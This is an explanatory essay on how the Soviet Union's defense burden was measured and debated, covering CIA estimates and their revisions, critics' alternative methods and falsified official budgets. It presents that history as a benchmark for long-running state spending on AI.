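# The Soviet defense burden as a benchmark for long-running state spending on AI

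## The Soviet defense burden and how a command economy paid for it

From the end of the Second World War until its dissolution in 1991, the Soviet Union maintained one of the world's largest militaries with a relatively poor economy. Economists measure such an effort by the defense burden, which is military spending as a share of national output. The Soviet burden is relevant to budgets for artificial intelligence (AI) because it is a long peacetime record of a state directing a large share of its output to one expensive technical purpose. Its size and duration provide a benchmark for a government that treated AI as the Soviet leadership treated arms.

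The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made the best-known estimates. In its final figures, which Noren sets out in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, the burden fell from 24 percent of gross national product in 1951 to 14 percent by 1959, then stayed between 14 and 16 percent from 1960 to 1990. So a claim that the Soviet Union spent "15 to 25 percent for decades" is about right at its lower end, but its upper end either describes the early 1950s or depends on evidence that scholars dispute.

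Even 15 percent is high. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003) puts the British burden at 15 percent in 1939 and the American burden at 11 percent in 1941. Both countries then roughly tripled their shares within a year because they were at war, whereas the Soviet Union stayed near the British figure for three decades. *The Politburo's Holy of Holies* describes this as a wartime level of spending through four decades of peace. The comparison fits the first months of a war better than its height, since the Soviet burden passed 60 percent at the worst of the fighting against Germany.

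### What the percentage is a percentage of

Gross national product (GNP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country's residents produce in a year. For the Soviet Union it was nearly the same as gross domestic product. Soviet statisticians preferred a narrower total, net material product, which left out most services and deducted depreciation, the wear and tear of buildings and machines. Because net material product was smaller than GNP, the same military spending was a larger share of it.

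Measured GNP also depends on the prices used. Established prices were the official Soviet prices, including taxes and subsidies. To measure the resources a product used up, economists convert these prices to factor cost by removing the taxes and adding back the subsidies. Taxes exceeded subsidies in the Soviet economy as a whole, so GNP was smaller at factor cost than at established prices.

Harrison divides one figure for 1980, 138 billion rubles, by each of the three totals. He could not confirm that the document it comes from is authentic, but only the arithmetic matters here.

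| Measure of Soviet output in 1980 | Billion rubles | 138 billion rubles as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Net material product, established prices | 454 | 30.4% |
| GNP, established prices | 619 | 22.3% |
| GNP, factor cost | 561 | 24.6% |

The measured burden changes by eight percentage points with no increase in soldiers or tanks. Spending and output also have to be in the same prices. The state subsidized arms production, so dividing the full cost of weapons by GNP at established prices gives too high a figure.

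In wartime, the measured burden could depend heavily on which year's prices were used. *Providing for Defense* (Harrison 2001) puts the 1942 burden at 33 percent of net material product in current prices and 61 percent of GNP at 1937 factor cost. Food prices had soared while mass production was making weapons cheaper, so current prices greatly understated the share of output going to the war. The CIA's estimate of 14 to 16 percent is a share of GNP in 1982 prices. According to Noren, using an earlier year's prices would make it slightly lower.

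### Plans, budgets and what was left for households

In a command economy the state sets output targets and prices, and it allocates materials and investment. The Soviet state ordered its factories to build tanks, but Harrison's 2003 paper explains why output plans alone could not determine who received what.

The planners began by fixing how much each branch of the economy would produce. Harrison sorts the products into three classes by who could use them. Food and clothing were good only for consumption, and households competed for them with the armed forces, which had soldiers to feed and clothe. Households, firms and the armed forces all competed for fuel, building materials, transport and electrical parts. Households had no use for machinery, but firms and the armed forces competed for it, and the same plants often made both industrial and military equipment.

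The leadership settled these contests through the state budget. It set one sum of rubles for investment and another for the military, and the ministries and the armed forces used that money to claim their goods. In Harrison's simplified model, the state raised this revenue by taxing away the profits of enterprises. Households consumed the food and clothing that the armed forces had not taken, along with any fuel, materials and other general goods left over from industry, investment and the military. Household consumption was the residual, so nobody had to set it directly.

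For a given level of output, any increase in the military or investment budget reduced civilian consumption unless the other budget was cut. The leadership could protect consumption by moving rubles from investment to arms, one for one, but capacity would then grow more slowly. If both budgets stayed the same, higher output of any kind helped households. This was true even of machinery, because the state could then take more of its share as machines and leave other goods for consumers.

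Alexander (1990), in *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition*, estimated that defense and investment together absorbed roughly 45 percent of Soviet GNP, compared with 20 to 25 percent in other developed industrial economies. Private household consumption was less than half of GNP, while 60 to 65 percent was normal elsewhere. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, complained that social and cultural programs were funded on a "residual principle", receiving what remained after the allocations to production, as Hildebrandt and Staugaard (1991) discuss in *The Changing Soviet Priority Economy*. His complaint was therefore about heavy industry at least as much as about arms.

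How much rubles governed the process is debatable. Drawing on archival research, Harrison reports that Stalin and his closest associates spent much more time on the annual budgets for construction and arms than on the supply plans for materials, which they approved after a brief look. Alexander, writing about the 1980s, treats the military's financial budget as an accounting device that came after the physical plans. In both accounts, households came last. The two may be describing different decades, since most of the archival work concerns the Stalin years. Harrison also concedes that his scheme may overstate the power of budgets. Some Soviet prices were flexible, so a larger appropriation could go to higher prices instead of more weapons, and the military did not always spend its increases.

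### First claim on people and materials

Labor was the cheapest thing the military acquired. After the war, Soviet workers had some freedom to change jobs, so firms had to pay enough to keep them. The state could pay conscripts far less because they feared the penalties for desertion.

Harrison argues that a bigger defense budget worked against better pay for soldiers. If total output is fixed, a bigger military budget takes goods out of the shops, and extra pay would only have sent soldiers to compete for what was left. Low pay also makes the defense burden look lighter than it was. Harrison and Davies (1997), in *The Soviet military-economic effort during the second five-year plan (1933-1937)*, note that economists usually value a soldier's service at its opportunity cost, which is the wage the soldier would have earned in a civilian job. By that standard, a conscript army costs a country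 more than its payroll.

The problem with materials was delivery. Soviet planners deliberately set targets that were hard to reach with the inputs available, hoping to make managers work harder. This routinely caused shortages, so even a generous allocation did not guarantee delivery. Alexander therefore separates the size of an allocation from the authority to get it delivered. Defense had both a large allocation and that authority. The gas fields of western Siberia received vast sums of money without the same authority, and the periodic campaigns to spread computers or improve farming often had neither.

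Factories filled military orders before those of other customers. Arms plants were the first to receive scarce equipment and advanced foreign machinery, whether bought or stolen. They attracted the better workers and managers with higher salaries, bonuses and housing. Military officers stationed in the plants could reject poor work, which civilian customers could rarely do. When an arms plant ran short of supplies, local Communist Party secretaries diverted them from civilian factories. The Military-Industrial Commission, a coordinating body attached to the Council of Ministers, made sure that ministries met their military obligations. Defense producers still preferred not to depend on outside suppliers, so the aviation ministry ran its own aluminum works and made its own tires.

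When the military was spared shortages, other sectors had to absorb them. Hildebrandt and Staugaard studied this effect with a small input-output model, a table of what each sector of an economy buys from the others. They reduced the capacity of the infrastructure sector and compared different rules for sharing the loss. When every sector took an equal proportional cut, all outputs fell together. When scarce inputs went to the users who valued them most, consumption and GNP fell by less. Under strict priority, defense met its target, but consumption and GNP fell more than proportionally, and civilian resources stood idle because the sectors lacked the missing input. The model is a prototype, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It suggests that the defense burden omits the output lost when civilian plants sat idle, since that output appears in neither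 the military budget nor GNP.

The military's priority had limits. Alexander describes officials at every level who knew how military demands affected everyone else and who resisted sudden changes in those demands. Hildebrandt and Staugaard also concede that the leadership would accept some cuts to defense in a severe shortage.

The line between the military and civilian economies was hard to draw. Barber, Harrison and colleagues (2000), in *The structure and development of the Soviet defence-industry complex*, describe the arms factories as assembly plants at the center of a much wider network. Under the plan for 1941, the defense budget bought directly from 10 of the 22 branches that produced material goods and related services. Counting the suppliers of those 10 branches, every branch that produced commodities was involved.

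### From the rearmament of the 1930s to the cuts after 1988

In the late 1920s Soviet leaders decided to build an industry that could mass-produce modern weapons, although, as Barber and colleagues show, they did not expect war soon. Measured at 1937 factor costs, the defense burden rose from 1.3 percent of GNP in 1928 to about 8 percent in 1937 and 17 percent in 1940, by which time the regular forces had grown from 586,000 to 4.2 million. It reached 61 percent in 1942 and 1943. The army demobilized after 1945, but the CIA's series, in 1982 prices, still puts the burden at 24 percent in 1951. Nikita Khrushchev then sent millions of servicemen home, and the burden fell to 14 percent by 1959. Spending grew quickly again in the 1960s as the state bought missiles, submarines, aircraft and space vehicles and, after Khrushchev's fall, enlarged its conventional forces. Arms purchases rose more slowly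 from 1970 and levelled off from 1975 to 1984, though spending on research and upkeep kept growing. Growth accelerated for the last time in Gorbachev's first three years. He announced reductions in December 1988, and purchases fell sharply.

Defense's share of Soviet GNP held steady at fifteen percent after 1960, but the military received much more over time because GNP kept growing, though ever more slowly. Richard Helms, then head of the CIA, told Congress in 1971 that the economy was now so large that even slow growth would add substantially to output, and that economic trouble would not force the leadership to give up particular military programs.

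In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) asked why the military budget had risen for two decades while the economy slowed. Becker doubted that foreign threats were a sufficient explanation and gave more weight to the leadership's priorities and the decision-making apparatus that preserved them. The CIA later concluded that arms purchases had stopped growing several years before Becker wrote, so slower economic growth may have begun to restrain the military earlier than it seemed at the time. Noren leaves open whether the leadership chose to stop increasing purchases or was forced to. Soviet publications could not have settled the question because the official defense budget was false for most of the postwar period, so the CIA based its percentages on its own counts of Soviet weapons and troops.

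## Estimates from counting weapons and troops: the CIA's method and its revisions

The CIA counted the weapons, troops and facilities that the Soviet military appeared to have, put a price on each, and added up the results. This method was direct costing, which the agency also called the building-block method. The burden of 14 to 16 percent comes from the last version of the calculation. In early 1975 the agency still put the burden at about 6 percent, so trust in the later figure depends on why the estimate changed.

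### From a count of weapons to a share of output

According to Harrison, CIA analysts used satellite photographs and other intelligence to estimate how much of every resource the Soviet military had used or stockpiled each year. They multiplied each quantity by a dollar price from a fixed base year, then added the results to get the cost of the Soviet military in constant dollars, which later inflation did not affect.

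To calculate the defense burden, the CIA's analysts needed costs in rubles. When they knew what the Soviet military paid for an item, they used that price. Otherwise they converted the item's dollar cost using a ratio meant to measure how many rubles Soviet industry needed to make what a dollar would buy in the United States.

The ratio of dollars to rubles varied by type of equipment. Helms (1967), in *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy*, put that year's investment in the missile defenses around Moscow at 100 million rubles, or $165 million, and investment in interceptor aircraft at 300 million rubles, or $720 million. That is $1.65 per ruble for missile defenses and $2.40 for interceptors. For 1968, Helms expected total spending of at least 21 to 23 billion rubles, or about $60 billion, which is roughly $2.70 per ruble.

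Many of the ratios rested on little evidence. According to Business Week's *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), the agency had few ruble prices for weapons, so it took most ratios from civilian goods that used similar technology. The agency's last full set of civilian prices dated from a Soviet price reform of 1955, and analysts had spent twenty years updating it with their own estimates of price trends.

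Besides weapons, the analysts had to price the troops, the fuel and repairs that kept the forces running, and military research. Research spending was hard to estimate because satellite photographs do not show what a laboratory spends. Helms's notes instead used the published Soviet budget for science, which "probably" covered most military and space research.

An invented country shows how the pieces fit together. It buys 1,000 tanks and 100 aircraft in a year, and it has 500,000 soldiers.

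| Item | Dollar cost (billions) | Rubles per dollar | Ruble cost (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tanks at $1 million | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 aircraft at $20 million | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 500,000 soldiers at $10,000 or 1,000 rubles | 5.0 | ruble pay known | 0.5 |
| Fuel, parts and repairs | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Research | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Total | 11.5 | | 4.5 |

If the country's GNP is 30 billion rubles, its defense burden is 4.5 divided by 30, or 15 percent. Soldiers make up 43 percent of the dollar total but only 11 percent of the ruble total, because their dollar cost is based on American wages.

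Procurement, the purchase of weapons and equipment, was the largest item in the CIA's estimates. *Rubles* (1985), a packet of papers the agency sent to the National Security Council, puts it at about two-fifths of Soviet defense spending from 1965 to 1984. Research and testing took about one-fifth. Operations and maintenance took slightly more than an eighth, and personnel slightly less. An error in weapons prices would therefore distort the total more than an error of the same proportion in any other category.

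The CIA compared its dollar totals with American defense spending and its ruble totals with Soviet GNP, so the ruble totals are the relevant ones for a benchmark of national effort. The agency warned that neither total measured military capability, which depends on what forces a country deploys and how it would use them.

### The revision of May 1976

Until the mid-1970s the CIA's figures described a burden that was falling, from about 12 percent of GNP in the mid-1950s to about 6 percent. In May 1976 the agency published new ones. Noren gives the old and new figures, in constant 1970 rubles:

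| | Previous estimate | May 1976 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion rubles | 40–50 billion rubles |
| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion rubles | 55–60 billion rubles |
| Annual growth, 1970–75 | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP, 1970–75 | under 8% | 11–13% |

Part of the spread in the new figures came from differing definitions of defense. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put 1970 spending at 40 to 45 billion rubles, counting only what the American defense accounts would include. A broader definition, closer to what the agency thought Soviet practice might be, gave a higher figure. It also covered items such as internal security troops, part of civil defense, and space programs that a civilian agency would have run in the United States.

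The agency attributed about 90 percent of the increase to a better understanding of ruble prices and costs, not to the discovery of a much larger army. Suppose analysts in the invented country learn that tanks and aircraft cost twice as many rubles as they had thought. The number of tanks and the dollar total stay the same, but the ruble cost of weapons rises from 2.1 billion to 4.2 billion, total spending rises to 6.6 billion, and the burden rises from 15 to 22 percent.

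Edward Proctor, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that Soviet arms production was "about half as efficient as we thought." The Soviet military was no stronger than the agency had believed, but it cost much more.

*The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* disputed this explanation by breaking the 1975 estimate into categories. Its totals are lower than Noren's, apparently because they use the narrower American definition.

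| Category, 1975 | Before (billion rubles) | After (billion rubles) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9% |
| Troop pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 | 24% |
| Replacement, maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 | 156% |
| Weapons and military construction | 5.5 | 21.0 | 282% |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 | 91% |

If arms factories were half as efficient as the CIA had thought, weapons should have cost twice as much, but the estimate for weapons and construction had nearly quadrupled. For inefficiency to explain the whole increase, arms factories would have to be a quarter as efficient as the CIA had thought, and only half as efficient as civilian industry. The magazine found nobody who believed this. It suspected that the CIA had also underestimated the number or quality of Soviet weapons.

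The objection shows that Proctor's "half" was too simple, but not that the agency had miscounted weapons. Some CIA officials told the magazine that the pricing error was worst for advanced weapons, which would explain why procurement rose more than anything else. If Soviet tanks had been more sophisticated than the agency thought, they would have cost more to build in America too, yet the revision barely changed the dollar cost of Soviet forces. Either the weapons were much as the CIA had described them, or its dollar prices were also too low. William T. Lee, a former CIA analyst and one of the agency's most persistent critics, thought that low dollar prices were a major part of the error.

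The way the CIA came to revise its estimate was also embarrassing. According to Business Week, the agency began yielding to pressure from outside critics and rival intelligence services in late 1974 or early 1975. It had obtained secret cost data on items such as ships, and Soviet equipment that Israel captured in the 1973 war was better than expected. A joint task force with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, doubled the share of spending that went to weapons. It then trimmed other categories so that the total stayed at about 6 percent of GNP, with 8 percent as the upper limit.

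Then one analyst from each agency got permission to look for the Soviet government's own secret figures. They found evidence that the CIA's total for 1970 was about half what it should have been. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former head of the DIA, said the CIA had wanted to "squelch the evidence" until James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary, insisted on a review. Graham took sides in the dispute, but his account fits the timing.

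Noren, giving the agency's side, writes that analysts had assigned new costs to almost every Soviet weapon, and that studies of maintenance and manpower had raised those parts of the estimate too. Intelligence on the size and composition of Soviet forces was also improving. But officials who had seen a central figure double within a year were not reassured. David Chu, an assistant secretary of defense, later told a panel reviewing the estimates that distrust of them was growing, particularly of their relationship to Soviet GNP.

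### Team B and the spending figures

Later writers sometimes attribute the higher spending figures to Team B, a group of outside experts led by the historian Richard Pipes. George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, invited the group in 1976 to write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic aims using the agency's secret evidence. Other outside panels in the same exercise looked at Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy.

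The CIA published its new ruble figures in May 1976, before Team B delivered its report in December, so Team B did not cause the revision. Team B argued that the agency's analysts exaggerated the economic limits on Soviet strategic forces. This was a judgment about what the Soviet leadership would be willing to pay for, and it was consistent with a burden of either 8 or 13 percent. The group did not recount or reprice Soviet forces or produce its own spending series.

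The confusion is understandable, because Graham had disputed the spending figures with the CIA before he served on Team B. *The Soviet 'threat'*, a hostile article in the British magazine Lobster, accuses Team B of "gross fraud" and refers to its "estimates" while discussing Soviet military spending. Any faults in Team B's account of Soviet intentions are not evidence against the 1976 repricing.

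### The discovery that arms purchases had stopped growing

For several years after 1976 the CIA told policymakers that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* puts spending at 35 to 40 billion rubles in 1967 and 53 to 58 billion in 1977. In April 1981 the agency completed a study that drew on more than 40 research projects. The agency concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to support the weapons programs already under way.

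By then the Soviet military had been buying weapons at a roughly constant rate for about five years. Analysts who reviewed the estimates in 1982 found that procurement had levelled off after 1975, and the CIA announced this in 1983. Total defense spending was still growing, at about 2 percent a year.

Analysts had missed the change partly because they inferred Soviet purchases from Soviet weapons programs. If a new missile was in development, they expected factories to produce it on schedule and in large numbers. Counts of actual production came later. In *Economics of Defense*, Bailey (1987), a US Air Force officer, reports that both the CIA and the DIA acknowledged a delay of about five years between an estimate and its confirmation.

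The finding was unwelcome in Washington, where President Ronald Reagan was citing the Soviet buildup as the reason for expanding the American military. Noren recalls a great deal of resistance in the Defense Department and at the top of the CIA. The agency issued the new estimates only after analysts had carefully rechecked the physical counts behind them.

The dispute soon became public. Kaplan's *Soviet arms budget stirs debate in US* (February 1983) reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had told Congress that Soviet spending was rising by 5 percent a year, while CIA analysts now thought growth since 1979 had been well below that. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA, Pentagon disagree on Soviet arms spending* (1983), the CIA estimated annual growth of 2 percent from 1978 to 1981. The DIA denied any slowdown and put growth over the previous decade at 6 to 7 percent.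 In an October 1983 cover note, *Sanitized Version of Paper Given to Joint Economic Committee* (CIA, 1983), the CIA's deputy director for intelligence singled out defense spending as a potentially controversial part of testimony the agency was about to declassify.

The argument went on for another two years. Robert Gates, then the deputy director, repeated the finding to Congress in November 1984. The press report *CIA – Soviets* (1985) says that when a declassified version came out the following February, Senator William Proxmire said it undercut much of the administration's case for higher military spending. Gates also told the committee that growth seemed to have picked up somewhat since 1983, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Spending Rate for Arms Held Cut by Soviet* (1985).

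In March 1986 the CIA and the DIA submitted a joint report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, they now agreed that Soviet spending had grown by 2 percent a year between 1974 and 1985, half the rate of the decade before, and that procurement had grown by only about 1 percent a year for most of that time. They still disagreed about the most recent years. Bailey reports that the DIA estimated procurement growth of 3 to 5 percent a year after 1981, while the CIA estimated almost no growth.

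Even at a constant rate of purchases, the Soviet Union was buying many new weapons every year. In the packet of 1985 papers, the CIA estimated that between 1976 and 1983 it bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles, more than 700 submarine-launched missiles, about 300 bombers, 5,000 fighters and more than 15,000 tanks. The slowdown did not reduce the defense burden, because the economy was slowing at about the same time.

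The agency was unsure why purchases had levelled off. Its published explanations included technical delays in new weapons, transport bottlenecks, shortages of energy and raw materials, and possibly a decision to hold spending down. Analysts drafted another paper arguing that the slower growth was probably part of the Soviet five-year plan for 1976 to 1980, but Noren says the draft "never saw the light of day." Whether the slowdown was planned or forced by production problems matters for judging how long a state can sustain such an effort.

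### The final series

The CIA produced its final series by recalculating the whole postwar period in 1982 rubles. The series falls from 24 percent of GNP in 1951 to the familiar 14 to 16 percent. The agency had earlier published several other figures.

| Estimate | Years it describes | Prices | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 1976 | early to mid-1970s | 1970 rubles | under 8% |
| May 1976 | 1970–75 | 1970 rubles | 11–13% |
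| October 1985 | 1965–84 | 1970 rubles | 13–14% |
| October 1985 | early 1980s | current rubles | 14–16% |
| Final series | 1960–90 | 1982 rubles | 14–16% |

Most of the difference among the last three rows comes from the choice of prices. The agency believed that costs had risen faster in the defense sector than in the rest of the economy, so weapons take a larger share of GNP when analysts value everything in later prices. Bailey describes a similar revision in 1986, which raised the estimated burden from 13–16 percent to 15–17 percent. The large correction came in 1976, and the later ones moved the figure by two or three points.

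The CIA said in 1985 that it had much more confidence in general trends than in year-to-year changes. The 1985 packet gives the current burden as "about 14 percent" in one paper and "about one-sixth" in another.

### Holzman and the problem of dollar prices

The dollar estimates were the most politically useful part of the CIA's work because anyone could compare them with the American defense budget. The CIA's *A Dollar Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1965-1975* puts the Soviet effort in 1975 at about $114 billion and the American one at $80 billion. In a series of articles beginning in 1980, the economist Franklyn Holzman argued that using dollar prices in such comparisons made the Soviet military look more expensive than it was.

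Holzman's argument concerns the index-number problem. Countries tend to use more of whatever is cheap at home. Soldiers were cheap for the Soviet Union and advanced equipment was expensive, so it had a large army. Pricing that army at American wages puts a high price on the resource the Soviet Union used most freely.

Suppose one country has 4 million soldiers and buys 1,000 aircraft a year, while the other has 2 million soldiers and buys 2,000 aircraft. In America a soldier costs $20,000 a year and an aircraft costs $20 million. In the Soviet Union a soldier costs 2,000 rubles and an aircraft costs 10 million rubles.

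| | Soviet forces | American forces | Soviet total as a share of the American |
|---|---|---|---|
| At dollar prices | $80bn + $20bn = $100bn | $40bn + $40bn = $80bn | 125% |
| At ruble prices | 8bn + 10bn = 18bn rubles | 4bn + 20bn = 24bn rubles | 75% |

For the same forces in both rows, the Soviet effort is a quarter larger than the American one at dollar prices and a quarter smaller at ruble prices. Both calculations are correct, and no single set of prices is the right one. Economists sometimes compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two ratios, which here is about 97 percent.

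American pay raises could also increase the dollar estimate. If Congress doubled military pay in this example, the dollar cost of the Soviet forces would rise from $100 billion to $180 billion, even if the forces themselves had not changed.

The CIA replied that the dollar figures had a limited purpose. *Soviet and US Defense Activities 1970-79* defines them as the cost of producing and manning, in the United States, a force of the same size and with the same weapons as the Soviet one, and of operating it as the Soviets did. This calculation is legitimate and gives a general sense of relative size. But it is a poor measure of how much more the United States would have to spend to be equally secure, since no American government would have built that force at those prices. Bailey reports that the CIA eventually announced it would switch to giving its estimates in rubles, to avoid mistaken comparisons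 and political use of the figures. That announcement comes close to conceding Holzman's point about how people used the numbers.

His objection weakens the burden estimate much less. The burden is a ratio of Soviet rubles to Soviet rubles, so American soldiers' pay doesn't affect it as long as analysts price Soviet troops at Soviet pay. In the example, the Soviet total is 18 billion rubles before and after the American pay raise. Dollar prices can still distort the burden through the conversion ratios for weapons, but that distortion, which the CIA was trying to correct in 1976, had made Soviet spending look too small.

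### Lee, Rosefielde and the charge of underestimation

Lee and the economist Steven Rosefielde made the opposite criticism, that the CIA was missing a large part of the Soviet buildup. In Harrison's summary, they argued that the agency could price only the weapons and activities it had detected, so its total was at best a lower limit. It kept its prices and quantities secret, so outsiders could not check them. They also argued that the agency misjudged how fast Soviet weapons were improving and how fast their costs were rising, and that its estimates proved wrong when new information arrived, as in 1976.

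The dispute about quality is over how to interpret price increases. Suppose a tank cost 100,000 rubles in 1965 and its replacement cost 150,000 rubles in 1975. If the new tank is 50 percent better, a factory making the same number of tanks has raised its real output by 50 percent. If it is no better, the whole increase is inflation. Lee and Rosefielde charged that the CIA attributed too much of such price increases to inflation and so understated the growth of Soviet military power.

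They also said that the agency had missed how much prices had risen and had therefore understated the cost of defense to the economy. Both complaints could be true, though they seem contradictory, if Soviet weapons prices had risen by more than the CIA knew. Captured equipment gave the complaints some support. The agency learned of features that Soviet armored vehicles had carried for several years only when Israel took large numbers of the vehicles in 1973.

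This dispute affects estimates of how long the Soviet Union carried a heavy defense burden. In 1977 some of the CIA's critics believed that defense spending had climbed from 8 or 9 percent of GNP in 1960 to 14 or 15 percent in 1975. That end point is close to the CIA's final figure, but in the CIA's series the share was about 15 percent for thirty years, rather than reaching that level only in the 1970s. Small errors in growth rates are enough to produce such a gap. If real military spending grew one percentage point a year faster than the CIA thought, and GNP grew as estimated, a burden of 15 percent in 1982 would imply about 12 percent in 1960.

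Donald Burton replied for the CIA in 1983. James Noren and Noel Firth, who had both worked on the estimates, continued to defend them after the Cold War, most fully in *Soviet defense spending* (Firth and Noren 1998). The agency held that its results varied in reliability, but that other evidence corroborated them and other intelligence services accepted them. It also denied that a leaked Soviet figure of about 50 billion rubles for 1970 had forced the revision, saying its analysts were already repricing Soviet weapons and would have reached the higher total anyway.

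This last claim has some merit. Business Week, which was critical of the CIA, reported that the agency was completing an overhaul of its ruble prices based on manuals from the Soviet price reform of 1967. The magazine's figures also make it unlikely that analysts just doubled everything to match the secret total, as it suggested they might have, because estimated spending on research rose by 9 percent while spending on weapons and construction nearly quadrupled. But one CIA analyst told the magazine, "I doubt we could ever have caught this by economic analysis." The repricing would probably have raised the estimate in time, but it is much less likely that it would have doubled the estimate in 1976 without the Soviet document.

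In 1983 the CIA's analysts lowered their estimate of the growth of Soviet defense spending, against the wishes of the Defense Department and some of their own superiors. This revision counts against the claim that the CIA changed its estimates only when outsiders forced it to, and against the idea that it adjusted them to suit its political surroundings.

The CIA was least able to answer the complaint about secrecy. Becker (1980), in *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure*, traced the public controversy to Soviet secrecy, the agency's reluctance to reveal its sources and methods, and the influence of the results on American military budgets. Outsiders could see that the total had doubled but could not redo the calculation. The agency gave assurances that other services agreed with it, but this was also weak evidence because those services may have relied on much of the same intelligence.

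Lee and Rosefielde each suggested that the CIA had gone along with a Soviet disinformation campaign. Rosefielde thought the low estimates had left the United States unprepared for war. Lee thought they had made the country too willing to sign arms control agreements when the Soviet economy had reached its limit and only the United States could have expanded its forces further.

Yet Harrison points out that Rosefielde's and Lee's own totals in rubles ended up close to the CIA's. Rosefielde's total is weaker support for the CIA's than Lee's is, because he started with the CIA's own weapons counts, supplemented and corrected them with the DIA's, and then priced the weapons differently. Any error in the counts could therefore affect both his figures and the CIA's. Lee worked mainly from published Soviet statistics on machinery, which did not depend on American counts of tanks and missiles.

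## Estimates from Soviet figures: published, announced and leaked

Scholars without access to satellite photographs had to work from Soviet figures, and the most obvious one was false. Each year the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, adopted a state budget with a single line for defense. Through the 1970s and early 1980s that line stayed between 17 and 18 billion rubles. In 1980 it was 17.1 billion, or 2.8 percent of GNP. Harrison points out in *Secrecy and State Capacity* (2017) that the population spent more than that on sugar and sweets in state shops. Because the economy grew while the defense line barely changed, the official burden appeared to shrink. In briefing notes for its director, the CIA (1978) dismissed the published sum as "obviously not all" of Soviet military spending.

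### How the published budget became false

Soviet defense budgets had once been mostly truthful. The prewar exception came in the early 1930s, when the Soviet Union joined disarmament talks in Geneva and Stalin's Politburo decided to understate military spending. By 1932, according to Harrison's article for the Hoover Institution, officials were hiding two-thirds of defense outlays under civilian headings. The talks collapsed, and in 1936 the government went back to publishing roughly accurate totals, as it continued to do after the war and into the 1950s.

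The best account of the later deception comes from Yuri Masliukov, who had run both the state planning agency and the Military-Industrial Commission, and Evgenii Glubokov, who had been a member of the commission. They wrote in 1999 that the Soviet Union cut its published military budget in 1963 to show good will, then proposed mutual cuts to the West eight times between 1973 and 1987. Real spending kept rising, but the small published budget made the proposals look sincere.

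Their own numbers suggest that the falsification began earlier. They put true defense spending in 1960 at 15.3 billion rubles, while the published budget was 9.3 billion. Harrison reasons that a gap this large could not have appeared suddenly, so the falsification must have begun some years before 1960.

Officials hid military spending by moving weapons purchases and military research to the part of the budget that financed the national economy, alongside subsidies and capital investment. The "defense" line then covered mainly the cost of running the armed forces. Western researchers had long suspected this, and the finance minister, Boris Gostev, admitted it in 1987, as Segrillo (1997) notes in *A questão do "fardo das despesas militares" na economia soviética*. Masliukov and Glubokov put true spending in 1980 at 48.9 billion rubles, so by their figures the government was again hiding about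 two-thirds of the total.

### Adding to the official budget

If the published line covered only pay and upkeep, the rest of defense spending might be elsewhere in the accounts. Several scholars and researchers at the DIA looked for it by counting some share of other state budget items, of the national income set aside for investment, or of additions to state reserves as spending on weapons, research and construction.

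The results depended almost entirely on how large a share they took. For 1980, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swedish parliament funds, supplemented the official budget with information from other sources and arrived at 48.7 billion rubles. The DIA's estimates were 96 and 107 billion. Subtracting the official budget of 17.1 billion leaves about 32 billion for SIPRI and 79 to 90 billion for the DIA.

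Critics complained that SIPRI relied too heavily on Soviet information and never set out its method precisely. The annual figures that Segrillo reproduces support these complaints. From 1961 to 1967, SIPRI's estimate is always between 1.96 and 1.98 times the official budget. In a later version of the series, spending rises by about 1.5 percent every year, from 42 billion rubles in 1970 to 48.7 billion in 1980. Actual military budgets are rarely that regular, so SIPRI was probably applying a rule of thumb.

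SIPRI's figure for 1980 is almost identical to the one Masliukov and Glubokov later gave, but the match could easily be a coincidence. Even SIPRI's collaborators doubted that the burden was so low. In a book the institute published in the late 1980s, scholars working from the Soviet budget and labor statistics put it at 10 to 15 percent of GDP, according to Foyen's *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*.

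### Lee's residual method

Lee estimated Soviet defense spending from industrial output instead of the defense budget. Soviet yearbooks reported the output of the machine-building industry, which made tractors, machine tools and refrigerators as well as tanks. He subtracted the machinery that went to other industries, civilian investment, consumers and stocks, using estimates where there were no reported figures. He attributed the remainder to military procurement, then added the other costs of defense.

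The weakness of this residual method is arithmetical. Suppose a country makes machinery worth 100 billion rubles, of which 80 billion is for civilian use and 20 billion is weapons.

| | Machinery output | Civilian uses | Remainder for weapons | Error in the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 100 | 80 | 20 | none |
| Output overstated by 3% | 103 | 80 | 23 | 15% |
| Civilian uses understated by 5% | 100 | 76 | 24 | 20% |
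| Both mistakes | 103 | 76 | 27 | 35% |

Total output is five times the remainder, so a percentage error in the total becomes five times as large in the remainder. Most statisticians would consider 3 percent a good margin of error for a country's machinery output, but it could put the remainder off by up to 15 percent.

The same problem affects growth rates. If machinery output and its civilian uses both grow by 6 percent a year for ten years, weapons output also grows by 6 percent a year, from 20 billion to about 36 billion rubles. But if the analyst believes that civilian uses grew by only 5 percent a year, the remainder is 49 billion rubles, and this error of one percentage point makes weapons output appear to have grown by more than 9 percent a year.

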